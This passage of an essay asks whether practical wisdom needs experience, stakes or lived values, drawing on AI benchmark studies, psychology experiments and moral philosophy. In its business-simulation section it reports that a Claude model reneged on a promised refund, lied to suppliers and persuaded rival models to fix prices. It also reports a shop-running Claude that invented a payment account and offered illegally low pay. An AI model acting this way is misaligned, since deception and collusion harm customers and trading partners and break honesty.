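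The better evidence comes from the expert panel, whose members often said that the models' answers included the right considerations but lacked "professional sense", for example about what is politically feasible or how far a plan will differ from what gets built. Deng and colleagues call this a phronetic deficit. However, the panel assessed only AI answers, so it is unclear whether they would have found this sense in a planner's written answers to the same questions. The appendix's example of the deficit is an eight-billion-parameter model that wrongly agreed that towns usually grow without planning guidance. The three commercial models, which also had no experience of working in a town, all got this question right.

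In another case, a housing developer's request would change the character of a neighbourhood. The models listed the arguments and concluded that the decision should balance everyone's interests. Deng and colleagues see this as a failure to take responsibility for a value choice, but they note that AI developers train models to sound balanced and avoid controversy. A model trained this way might withhold a recommendation it was able to make.

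Deng and colleagues claim that practical wisdom comes from embodied experience that no amount of text can replace. They present this as true by definition rather than inferring it from the scores, so no score could refute it. To test an empirical version of the claim, they would have to train models on more and better text and see whether the panel's complaint persisted. They list a similar question for future research, asking whether further training on planning material would remove the failings.

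### How far new information should shift a diagnosis

The script concordance test, used in medical schools, comes closer to testing practical judgment. A doctor reads about a patient, considers a possible diagnosis or treatment, and then learns one more fact. She rates how much that fact should change her opinion, usually on a five-point scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Often no rule gives the answer, and experienced doctors disagree.

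The usual scoring gives credit for an answer according to how many members of an expert panel chose it. Suppose a doctor is considering a blood clot in the lung for a patient with chest pain, and learns that the patient has just got off a long flight. Six of ten panel members answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0. A test-taker then gets full credit for +1, 3/6 or half for +2, a sixth for 0, and nothing for a negative answer.

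Scores on these tests rise with training. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports average scores of 51.6 for 70 medical students, 71.2 for 38 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 76.7 for 47 specialists. Most of the improvement came between medical school and residency, when people start to treat patients under supervision. But residents have also read more than students, and students with poor judgment may be less likely to become residents.

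In 2025 McCoy and colleagues published a much larger comparison in the journal *NEJM AI*. They used 750 questions from ten sets to compare ten language models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending (fully qualified) physicians. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by its GPT-4o at 63.9%, while its o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The better models equalled or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, notes that the same models usually do much better on multiple-choice medical exams.

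The models chose the ends of the scale too often, and they tended to change their answers when the new fact was irrelevant. These look like errors that experience corrects. A doctor who has seen hundreds of patients with chest pain knows that many of their details do not matter. The errors are some evidence that these models had not learned from text how much weight to give facts.

However, the scoring also affects how bad the error looks. In the example, a model that answered +2 would lose half the credit even though it shifted in the same direction as most of the panel. The panel could also be wrong, and nobody checks whether the patient had a clot. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) acknowledge in *Script Concordance Tests* that they are inferring that people who agree with the panel use the information well. That inference seems reasonable when doctors get prompt feedback on their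 judgments. When they don't, the test may reward a model for sharing the profession's mistakes, as it would have rewarded support for bloodletting when most doctors believed in it. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

### Diagnosing real patients

The most favourable result for AI comes from a 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science*, which tested a version of OpenAI's 2024 model o1. One task used 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the model included the correct diagnosis in its list of possible diagnoses 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. In another task, the model and two attending physicians diagnosed the same real emergency patients. The model was right 67% of the time and the physicians 50% to 55%, based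 on the information available when patients first arrived.

The emergency comparison is the more convincing of the two because the doctors and the model saw the same cases. allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that five of the study's six experiments took the doctors' scores from earlier papers, with different cases and graders. He adds that the gap in the emergency task was no longer statistically significant once the hospital had finished its tests. So the model's advantage was largest when the least information was available, which is when we might expect experience to help most.

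Another 2026 study seems to have found the opposite. It tested 21 models on 29 written cases presented in stages, with medical students grading the answers. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that models were good at naming a final diagnosis but struggled at the start of a case. Science-Based Medicine reports failure rates above 80% for the initial list of possible diagnoses in every model and below 40% for the final diagnosis. But these figures don't show how doctors would have done on the same cases. The start of a case is difficult for everyone, so a model can do badly there and still do better than a doctor.

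Steven Novella, the neurologist who wrote the Science-Based Medicine article, objects to written cases more generally. Whoever wrote up the case has already decided which facts matter, often knowing how it ended. A model that answers well may be relying on the writer's judgment. The emergency cases in the *Science* study partly avoid this problem, because staff wrote the notes before anyone knew the outcome. But a trained person still had to question the patients and decide what to write down.

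Prospective studies, which follow patients from the start, should make this kind of hindsight less likely. *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic* compared diagnoses for 120 patients at one lung clinic. The physicians' first diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis for 90.8% of patients, compared with 65.0% for ChatGPT-5.2, 63.3% for Microsoft Copilot and 48.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, all much newer models than o1. However, the models received only structured data and chest X-rays, while the doctors could examine and question the patients. The reference was also a physician's diagnosis, which the first diagnosis may have influenced. The result fits the idea that a patient's record leaves out something doctors use, but it doesn't show that doctors need years of practice to use it.

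Few studies report what happened to patients. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 visits in which some clinicians received warnings from a system built on GPT-4o and others did not. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with warnings. In that group, 3.8% of patients later reported that they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily have been due to chance, so any benefit to patients was too small for the study to detect. The clinicians decided which warnings to follow, so the study did not measure the system's judgment alone.

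### Experts as the standard

Most of these studies treat the opinion of one or more experts as the correct answer, though experts often disagree. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three classes of heart risk. Their agreement with the reference answers was measured by kappa, a statistic that is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The clinicians' scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, with a pooled score of 0.52. Five of the 11 models equalled or beat the pooled score. But some of the models' answers were wrong by two classes, such as low risk for a patient at very high risk, and no clinician made an error that large.

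Researchers increasingly use AI models to judge other models' answers because experts are expensive. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes a judge that learns to score answers as a panel of physicians would, and warns that the judge also inherits the panel's biases. It adds that existing tests may reward models for recognising a familiar pattern early, without checking whether they revise their answers as a case develops. *ROUNDS* (2026) tests how models revise a diagnosis over several turns, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. When two resident physicians reviewed a sample of 70 answers, they confirmed only 68.7% of the matches the judge had accepted.

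Newer models do better on tests of this kind, but it is unclear how they compare with doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026) tested eight AI pipelines on giving second opinions in 190 cases and scored their diagnoses, management plans and safety. GPT-5.6 Sol came first on every measure. The paper concludes that only prospective studies can show how such opinions affect clinicians' decisions and patients' care.

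### Giving a good answer and running a business

A person can know the right answer to a case and still handle it badly. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) examines this by having a model act as a general practitioner, who can order tests at a price and must then treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. A program checks the final action against a clinician-validated label, and an AI judge scores the diagnosis and treatment. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 70.0 for diagnosis and 46.0 for treatment. GPT-5.4 scored lower for diagnosis, at 64.1, but higher for treatment, at 53.2. The scores barely changed when a different AI model acted as judge.

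Business simulations go further, because each decision changes the problems that come next and the final balance doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In February 2025, Andon Labs introduced Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for months. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. The only human player ended with $844 after five hours. But the model's worst run ended with $476. In one run it acted as if a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to find the stock and declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime.

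In November 2025, Andon Labs released a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. By then the leading models could usually keep track of a business for the whole year, but they still finished far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good player could make.

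Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its final balance, also earned some of its money dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. When it competed with other models, it persuaded them to fix prices. It had become better at running a shop but less honest, rather as Aristotle's professional soldiers became more skilful without becoming braver. The balance measures only how well a model pursues profit, so a higher balance is not evidence of practical wisdom in Aristotle's sense.

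Anthropic has tried something similar with real goods and customers. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It also claimed that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

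By December 2025 newer versions of Claude were running the shop, and most of the weekly losses had stopped. But Anthropic had also provided better tools for tracking stock and customers, and had made the model look up prices and delivery times before quoting an order. Anthropic thought these procedures, which would also help a careless human shopkeeper, were among the most useful changes. Other weaknesses remained. The model was ready to sign a contract to buy onions in the future at a fixed price until someone pointed out that US law forbids such contracts. It also offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage.

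In both projects, the mistakes that became rarer were mostly failures to keep track of money, stock and earlier events. The remaining errors in the shop came more from eagerness to please and from not considering whether a deal was legal. A human shopkeeper might learn to avoid these errors after losing money or paying a fine. But Claude presumably knew the relevant facts already, since much has been written about minimum wages, and it failed to use them at the right moment.

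### Why none of these systems is a pure non-actor

These results can't settle whether sound judgment requires acting in the world, because all the systems had learned from people who acted. Their training text includes case reports, court records, business memoirs and complaints from shopkeepers who ran out of stock. A model's correct diagnosis of a patient shows at most that the model didn't need experience of its own.

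Most recent systems have also learned from practice. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. At first they mainly rewarded answers that people liked. Since about 2024 they have also relied heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and increasingly on longer tasks in which the model uses software and sees the results. So when a 2026 model runs a shop better than a 2025 model, it may have learned more from text or from practice, or it may be larger. Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell which.

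These causes are hard to separate in the script concordance scores. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason at length before answering, but the model scored 5.7 percentage points below GPT-4o, which had no such training. PcMED Project suggests that such training may make models less flexible when a case is uncertain. But o3 had more of it and scored higher than both models.

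If reinforcement learning does make models overconfident, the cause could be how developers reward answers. Suppose a model assigns a diagnosis a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, naming the diagnosis has an expected score of 0.3 points, while answering "I don't know" scores zero. *ROUNDS* also favors guessing, because it counts a refusal to choose as an error. Training with a Brier score would reward the model for reporting the 30%. Practice can therefore improve or damage a model's judgment, depending on what developers reward.

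### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would start with one model and vary only its later training. Researchers could make three copies of a model trained only to predict text, and prepare each in a different way to run a simulated business.

| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| Reader | None |
| Watcher | Studies a full record of everything the actor did, including its reasons and the results |
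| Actor | Makes the decisions itself and learns from the results |

The researchers would then test all three on businesses that none of them had seen, and score them by the money they made. If the watcher beat the reader, feedback would have helped. If the actor also beat the watcher, acting would have some benefit that even a complete record can't provide. Testing only an actor against a reader, as most comparisons of old and new models in effect do, would mix the two benefits. The researchers should also test the copies as advisers, with the same person or program carrying out their recommendations, because a copy might have good judgment but be bad at using the software.

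The same test would be slower and more expensive in medicine, where the researchers would have to assign patients at random to doctors advised by one copy or another. Suppose 70% of patients recover with the watcher's advice and 75% with the actor's. The trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and many more if doctors often ignored the advice.

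The forecasting experiment by Turtel and colleagues meets some of these conditions, since they compared one model before and after training and scored its forecasts against real events. But the forecasts couldn't affect those events, so the experiment shows the value of feedback but not the value of intervening.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney came closer to comparing learning by acting with learning by watching in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained pairs of neural networks on Atari video games. One network in each pair chose the moves, and both learned from the same moves and results, in the same order. Otherwise, the networks differed only in their random starting settings. When the passive network played, it usually did far worse than the active one. One likely reason is that each network sometimes overestimates how good a move is. The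 active network can correct this by trying the move and learning from the result, but the passive one keeps its mistake if its partner never makes that move. The gap shrank considerably when the passive network chose the moves for a modest share of the training.

This is better evidence for the value of acting than anything in the medical or planning studies, because the two networks had the same information. But they began with no knowledge of the games and were given no explanation of their partner's moves. A language model starts with far more knowledge, and the system that Lampinen and colleagues trained on recordings learned to experiment even though it never acted during training. The passive network's mistaken judgments also went untested, whereas people can test an adviser's judgments by following some of its recommendations.

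## Whether having something to lose improves judgment

Neither of the Atari networks had anything to lose, and a program that ruined a simulated business would start another. A fire commander who misjudges whether a floor will hold may lose a colleague and have to live with it. Many people think this risk makes her a better judge, and they distrust advice from anyone who won't suffer for being wrong. Stakes could help by making people learn more from their mistakes, or by producing feelings that deter them from bad options. Some philosophers go further and hold that a system to which nothing matters isn't judging at all.

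### Learners who take their mistakes to heart

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, developed the best-known argument about learning. They divided the path from novice to expert into five stages. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Stuart Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates these with a learner driver. At first she follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. Next she learns to recognise things that no rule can describe, such as the sound of a straining engine. By the third stage, competence, she notices so much that she has to decide what to attend to without a rule to follow, so she can't blame her instructor's rules if the car then skids.

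Dreyfus thinks a learner's progress depends on whether she accepts this responsibility. If she does, her elation and remorse strengthen the ways of seeing a situation that worked and weaken the ones that failed, until the important features stand out by themselves. If she retreats to the safety of rules, she never gets beyond competence. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, which found that those who avoided emotional involvement stopped improving and eventually burned out.

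This argument only partly supports the idea that stakes improve judgment. Dreyfus says that it helps to take responsibility for one's choices, and even to brood over them move by move, but that fear of looking foolish and the thrill of victory don't help. A chess player can take responsibility and brood in this way after a friendly game with nothing at stake, and an adviser could do so if somebody told her what came of her advice.

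The evidence for the claim is thin. The brothers' original report, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities*, drew on careful descriptions of how people acquire skills, which can't show how the same people would have done with less feeling. Benner's nurses may have become detached because they had stopped improving. The brothers also had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He still outplayed a slightly weaker master. This suggests that experts can play well with little conscious calculation, but it doesn't show that emotion made Kaplan an expert.

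If feelings strengthen lessons, they will also strengthen wrong ones. The hiring manager who saw 17 of her 20 choices succeed would trust her judgment even more if she felt proud of them. A manager whose new process fails in its first month will probably drop it sooner if the failure hurts.

The mechanism that Dreyfus describes doesn't obviously need feelings either. Reinforcement learning also strengthens the moves that led to a win, and AlphaZero used it to become stronger than any human player at chess, one of Dreyfus's main examples, without any apparent fear or remorse. Dreyfus may still be right about people, who rarely practise for years at something they don't care about.

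### Feelings as warnings

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that emotion also helps at the moment of decision. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, people have bodily reactions to options that resemble ones that went badly before, and these reactions can steer them away from those options before they know why. He based the idea on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. Some of these patients did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions about money and work.

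In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task, a card game that reproduces the problem in a laboratory. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, choosing from four decks each time. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss.

| Decks | Gain per card | Average losses per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
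| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

Nobody tells the players any of this. Healthy players usually try A and B first, because they pay more, and move to C and D after some heavy losses. The patients kept returning to A and B.

In 1997 the team repeated the game while measuring how much the players' skin sweated, and paused regularly to ask what they thought was going on. Before healthy players could explain why, they began to sweat more when about to draw from the bad decks and began to avoid those decks. The six patients never developed this sweat response. Three of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

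Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with healthy players but asked them much more specific questions. Players knew which decks were better far earlier than the Iowa team had thought, early enough for this knowledge to explain their choices. They reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the new experiment had included no patients and no skin measurements, so the players could have had the feeling as well as the knowledge. But when other researchers later measured both, they found that most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and found no warning reaction before then.

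Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah are among the researchers who have questioned what exactly is wrong with these patients (Stocco and Fum, 2007). The bad decks start with a run of gains, so every player first learns that they are the best decks and then has to unlearn it. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, the patients did about as well as healthy people. The patients' main difficulty may therefore be unlearning their first lesson, which would be a problem with using feedback.

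Whichever explanation is right, the three patients who understood the game could have given another player good advice, even though they failed to act on what they knew themselves. Three patients are very few, but their case suggests that feelings may matter more for carrying out a decision than for recognising a good one. The game also used play money, so whatever the healthy players felt, they had nothing real to lose.

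### Paying people to get it right

Experimenters can test the effect of stakes more directly by paying people for good answers. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance, although higher pay often made results less variable. Introducing pay made a difference more often than raising it.

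Pay helped mainly where extra effort or attention was useful. In a study by Libby and Lipe, people tried to remember 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. Those who earned money for each correct item recalled 12.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. But when people only had to recognise the checks in a longer list, the averages were 16.3 and 15.8.

Pay may also improve people's choices by helping them put up with boredom. Suppose a red light comes on in 60% of trials and a green one in the rest, at random. Someone who always bets on red will be right 60% of the time. People tend to bet on red only about as often as it comes up, which makes them right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. When the pay goes up, they move closer to always betting on red.

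In some studies, pay made judgment worse. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from students' grades who would win honours, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right. Participants who could earn ten cents a trial were more likely to abandon the formula and got 63% right. The difference is small, but Camerer and Hogarth connect it with the many fields in which experts predict less accurately than formulas do. People with more to lose may try harder to beat a formula when they would do better to follow it.

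Camerer and Hogarth did not choose their studies systematically, and they invite readers to treat the review as an informed essay. Most of the payments were also small, so one could object that people would reason properly if the stakes were high. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this objection with 1,236 students in Nairobi. The bonus for a correct answer was either $1.30 or $130, depending on the session. For most of the students, the larger bonus was more than a month's income.

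One question was how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. About 1% of women her age have the disease. The test detects 80% of cancers but comes back positive for 9.6% of women without cancer. Of 1,000 women, about 8 of the 10 with cancer and 95 of the 990 without it will test positive, so her chance of having cancer is 8/103, or about 8%. Most people give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is.

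Students who could win the large bonus spent about 40% longer on the questions, but in five of the six tasks they made about as many errors as the other students. The exception was a set of trick questions to which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, where the share of correct answers rose from 38% to about 48%. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 economists and students to predict the results, and on average they expected the larger bonus to improve performance by 25%. They were probably wrong because high stakes can make people think for longer but can't give them a method they don't have.

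These experiments took about an hour, so they don't test Dreyfus's claim about learning over years. Camerer and Hogarth think incentives surely matter for whether people acquire skills. But they also report Vernon Smith and James Walker's estimate that one session's experience of an auction improved bidding about as much as multiplying pay by ten. An adviser that gets plenty of feedback may therefore need stakes less.

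Stakes change what people choose, even when they don't improve how people think. In one study that Camerer and Hogarth describe, 31% of participants said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9% did when they had to pay. People are also usually more cautious with real gambles than with imaginary ones. So an adviser with nothing to lose might recommend a bigger risk than the client would want to take. Asking the client beforehand may not solve this, since her answer would also be hypothetical.

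### Answering to other people

At work, people often have something to lose because they must explain themselves to others. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that this can reduce bias, increase it or have no effect. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and when that audience cares more about how they reached their conclusion than about the result. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

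These conditions matter because they remove the easy ways to satisfy an audience. Someone who knows what her boss thinks can agree with him, and someone who has already announced a decision will look for ways to defend it. Someone who can do neither has to think of the objections herself and answer them. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, even when other information was more accurate.

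An adviser who never acts can still answer to the kind of audience that helps judgment. For example, a hospital could require its adviser to defend each recommendation to doctors who have not yet said what they think. By contrast, a commander whose promotion depends on results has a lot at stake, but a lucky result can protect her from criticism for a bad decision.

This also suggests that giving an AI system more to lose could make its advice worse. Training a system on people's ratings puts it in much the same position as the advertising staff. If it can predict what the raters believe, it can get a good rating by agreeing with them, and a larger reward would only strengthen its tendency to agree.

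### Judging other people's problems

Sometimes people seem to think better when the problem isn't theirs. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named this effect after the biblical king, who gave others wise advice but managed his own life badly. They studied 104 students who were in relationships. Half imagined that their own partner had cheated on them, and half that a close friend's partner had cheated on the friend. The students then answered questions about whether they needed more information, how important it was to look for a compromise, how far they had considered the other people's perspectives, and how many ways things might turn out. Those who thought about a friend scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher overall, a very large difference.

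In a second experiment, some students thought about their own case but used their own name and "he" or "she" where they would normally say "I". Their scores were close to those of students who thought about a friend. So a person with a lot at stake may be able to get some of the benefit of an outsider's view by imagining that she is an outsider. In a third experiment, people aged 60 to 80 showed the same gap as people aged 20 to 40, and were no wiser about such conflicts overall.

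Frank and MacDonald (2018) checked the data from the second experiment and found that the original researchers had left five participants out of the analysis without reporting it. With some help from those researchers, they still reproduced the main result. New experiments have usually found the effect as well. *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) found it in a study of 399 people. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it looked clearer among American than Chinese participants.

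The effect is probably much smaller than it first appeared. Lin, Zheng and Wang, in *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, combined 20 samples from six papers and found an average difference of 0.32 standard deviations, so a typical person thinking about someone else's conflict scores higher than about 62% of people thinking about their own. The average was 0.48 in the smaller samples but 0.22 in the larger ones. This pattern can arise when small studies that find no effect go unpublished, and Lin and colleagues did not test for this.

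A higher score also may not mean better judgment. A student who sees no point in compromising with an unfaithful partner loses marks, although leaving might be the wise decision. One question in the second experiment asked whether a person should put the relationship above their own interests, which is easier to agree with when a friend would make the sacrifice. The scenarios were imaginary, so nobody could check how the decisions turned out. Still, the studies suggest that people consider a problem more broadly when they have less to lose from it, which is an advantage for an adviser.

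### Whether a judge has to care

Someone who advises a friend has little to lose but still cares what happens. The philosopher John Haugeland thought machines lack this kind of concern. Dreyfus recalls him saying that chess programs are good at achieving their goal but, when it comes to winning, "they do not give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed the idea in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. He calls what computers do "reckoning" and accepts that they may do it far better than people. In his view, judgment also requires a commitment to the world the calculations are about. A doctor, for example, has to care whether her account of a patient is true of the actual patient, and be ready to give it up if it isn't.

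Suppose two advisers give a commander equally good answers to every question she asks, but only one cares about the crew. The crew would be equally safe with either, so the commander would have no reason to pay more for the one who cares. If Smith insists that only the caring adviser exercises judgment, he seems to be making a claim about what the word "judgment" means, as on the constitutive reading of "requires".

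Smith's best reply is that good advisers do more than answer questions. Suppose someone tells both advisers that the floor feels spongy but asks only which window to open next. Both name the right window, but the one who cares about the crew also tells them to get out. Haugeland thought commitment involves refusing to tolerate what can't be right. A committed scientist who gets an impossible result checks her instruments and her method, and if the result survives, she reconsiders the theory. Dreyfus's account of learning could explain part of this, since he thinks danger stands out to an involved expert without her looking for it.

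The illegally low wage that Claude offered in Anthropic's shop seems to fit this reply, since nobody had asked about the law. But people who care also miss things. The commander who rescued the woman from the highway sign clearly wanted to save her, but he didn't consider whether the belt would fit.

Researchers could also test the reply by giving advisers 100 case files, ten of which contain a serious problem unrelated to the question asked. They would need to count false alarms as well, because an adviser who warned about every file would catch all ten problems and be useless. If an adviser warned about 12 files and caught nine of the problems, three-quarters of its warnings would be worth acting on.

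If a system to which nothing matters did as well on this test as experienced people who care, including in unfamiliar kinds of cases, it would be hard to say what its advice lacked. If it did worse, the cause might be that it doesn't care, or that its developers had rewarded it only for answering the question. They could find out which by rewarding it for raising serious problems nobody had mentioned. The retrained system might then get the crew out of the building, even if it still didn't care, as Haugeland would probably say.

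Having something to lose can stop people from speaking up. A junior firefighter may care about the crew and notice that the floor is soft, but say nothing because he is afraid of annoying his commander. An adviser with no career to protect doesn't have that reason to keep quiet.

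## Whether we must live by values to find out if they are right

A fire commander and a junior firefighter who disagree about whether a floor is safe both want the crew to survive, so they will find out who was right when somebody crosses it. But they can't learn from the result how much danger to a crew is worth accepting to save a stranger's house. That is a question about ends, and Aristotle thought a practically wise person judges ends well too. Some philosophers hold that people can test a value only by living by it. If they are right, people might never find out which values are good through a long reflection that consisted entirely of argument.

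### An upbringing as an experiment

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to try different ways of living, which he called "experiments of living", as long as they don't harm others. He thought the young should learn what earlier generations had found out, but he gave three reasons why adults shouldn't simply follow custom. The experience behind a custom may have been narrow, or people may have misread it. The custom may suit most people but not a particular person. And someone who follows even a good custom only because it is the custom gets no practice at choosing, an ability Mill thought needs exercise just as muscles do.

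A wider and more accurate record of how different people's lives went would deal with much of this. It wouldn't give anyone practice at choosing, but people can also practise on other people's problems, as livestock judges do on other people's cattle.

Mill's own childhood was an experiment of this kind. His father, James Mill, was a leading figure in a group that promoted Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*. Bentham held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount, so James Mill tried to bring up a son who would take pleasure in whatever increased the general happiness. He seemed to have succeeded, because by 20 his son wanted above all to reform the world. In the autumn of 1826, the younger Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about at once. He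 realised that he would not, and he was depressed for months. He began to recover when a memoir's account of a father's death moved him to tears, and he later found lasting help in Wordsworth's poems.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, reads Mill's collapse as evidence against his father's account of the good. Mill had acquired the desires that were supposed to make him happy, but they didn't. Poetry helped him, although on Bentham's theory it is no better than any other pastime that gives as much pleasure. Mill later distinguished higher pleasures from lower ones and counted dignity and beauty as separate values. This later view explains both his collapse and his recovery. Anderson also argues that theories like Bentham's are self-effacing, meaning roughly that people live better if they believe something else.

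One life is weak evidence for all this. Mill had recently edited five volumes of Bentham's manuscripts, and his friend Alexander Bain blamed the crisis on overwork. Depression also often lifts without any change of philosophy. But if the crisis was a test, it was an odd one, because the reforms Mill wanted had not happened. He only had to imagine their complete success and notice that he felt no joy, though this required feelings of his own. Anderson could learn the result by reading Mill's autobiography.

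### Burning down the house to roast the pig

The American philosopher John Dewey treated value judgments as hypotheses. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he argued that calling something good means more than saying we like it, because it also claims that the thing will still satisfy us once we know its causes and consequences. In his view, we test this claim by acting on it.

Dewey's *Theory of Valuation* (1939) borrows an example from a comic essay by Charles Lamb. A house burns down with pigs inside, and the people who find them discover that roast pork is delicious. After that, they burn down a house whenever they want some. They are right about the taste, but they have judged the end without considering what they lose by burning down houses. Dewey thought people make less obvious versions of this mistake whenever they choose their ends first and look for means afterwards.

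People can notice the problem without losing a house. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey described deliberation as a dramatic rehearsal, in which we imagine trying out competing courses of action. He thought its great advantage was that we can take back an imagined act but not a real one. The commander who imagined turning the injured woman over to fit a harness was rehearsing in this sense.

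An adviser who never acts can also rehearse a choice in imagination. It has to predict what would happen and how the people involved would feel about it. On Dewey's account, someone deliberating about her own life learns how she would feel from her reaction to the imagined scene, as Mill did. An adviser whose feelings differ from hers, or that has none, must infer her reaction from what it knows about her and people like her. This makes a mistake more likely when she is unusual.

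### What the abolition of slavery tested

Anderson has since applied the idea of experiments in living to whole societies. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging whether a change in norms is progress by looking at how it happened. If people reached the new norms by correcting their biases or by trying out new ways of living, that is some reason to think the new norms are better. People tend to call a change progress if they like the result, and looking at how the change happened avoids assuming the answer in this way.

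Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, argues that power biases people's moral beliefs and that the usual methods of moral philosophy often fail to correct them. Her main example is slavery. American abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, largely without effect. Slaveholders accepted the rule too, but many took it to mean only that they should treat slaves as they would want a master to treat them.

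The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells a story that Anderson uses to open a lecture. John Newton captained a slave ship before he wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". He was deeply religious, and he tortured and killed people on his voyages without moral scruples. He looked back on this with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. Newton had lived by a slave trader's values for years and seen the results every day, but he did not treat the captives' suffering as evidence that he was doing wrong.

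Thomas Clarkson learned by reading what the man who took part in the slave trade had failed to learn from experience. In 1785 he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He knew little about the subject, so he read what he could find, including a collection of reports by the American campaigner Anthony Benezet. He won the prize and concluded that if his essay was true, somebody ought to end the trade. Two years later he helped to found the British campaign against it.

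In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) points out that Haiti, Jamaica, the United States and every other society that abolished slavery had to try out some system of free labour. She treats these attempts as experiments in living, and it was not obvious what would count as success. After Jamaica's slaves became fully free in 1838, many left the plantations to farm their own plots, and sugar exports fell sharply. Planters saw this as a failure, but for many freed people, working their own land was the point of being free. Anderson argues that people are more likely to correct a shared moral bias if everyone affected can help design and interpret the experiment. In her view, freed people's disputes over the terms of their work were critical in shaping how others understood freedom.

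This is a good example of practice teaching people about values, since nobody in 1785 could have read how these disputes would go. But Clarkson had concluded that slavery was wrong almost 50 years before Britain freed its slaves, so he can't have learned it from experiments with free labour. The experiments mostly taught people what should replace slavery. Anderson's evidence about the Golden Rule also concerns whether arguments persuade people who profit from a wrong, which even a sound argument may fail to do.

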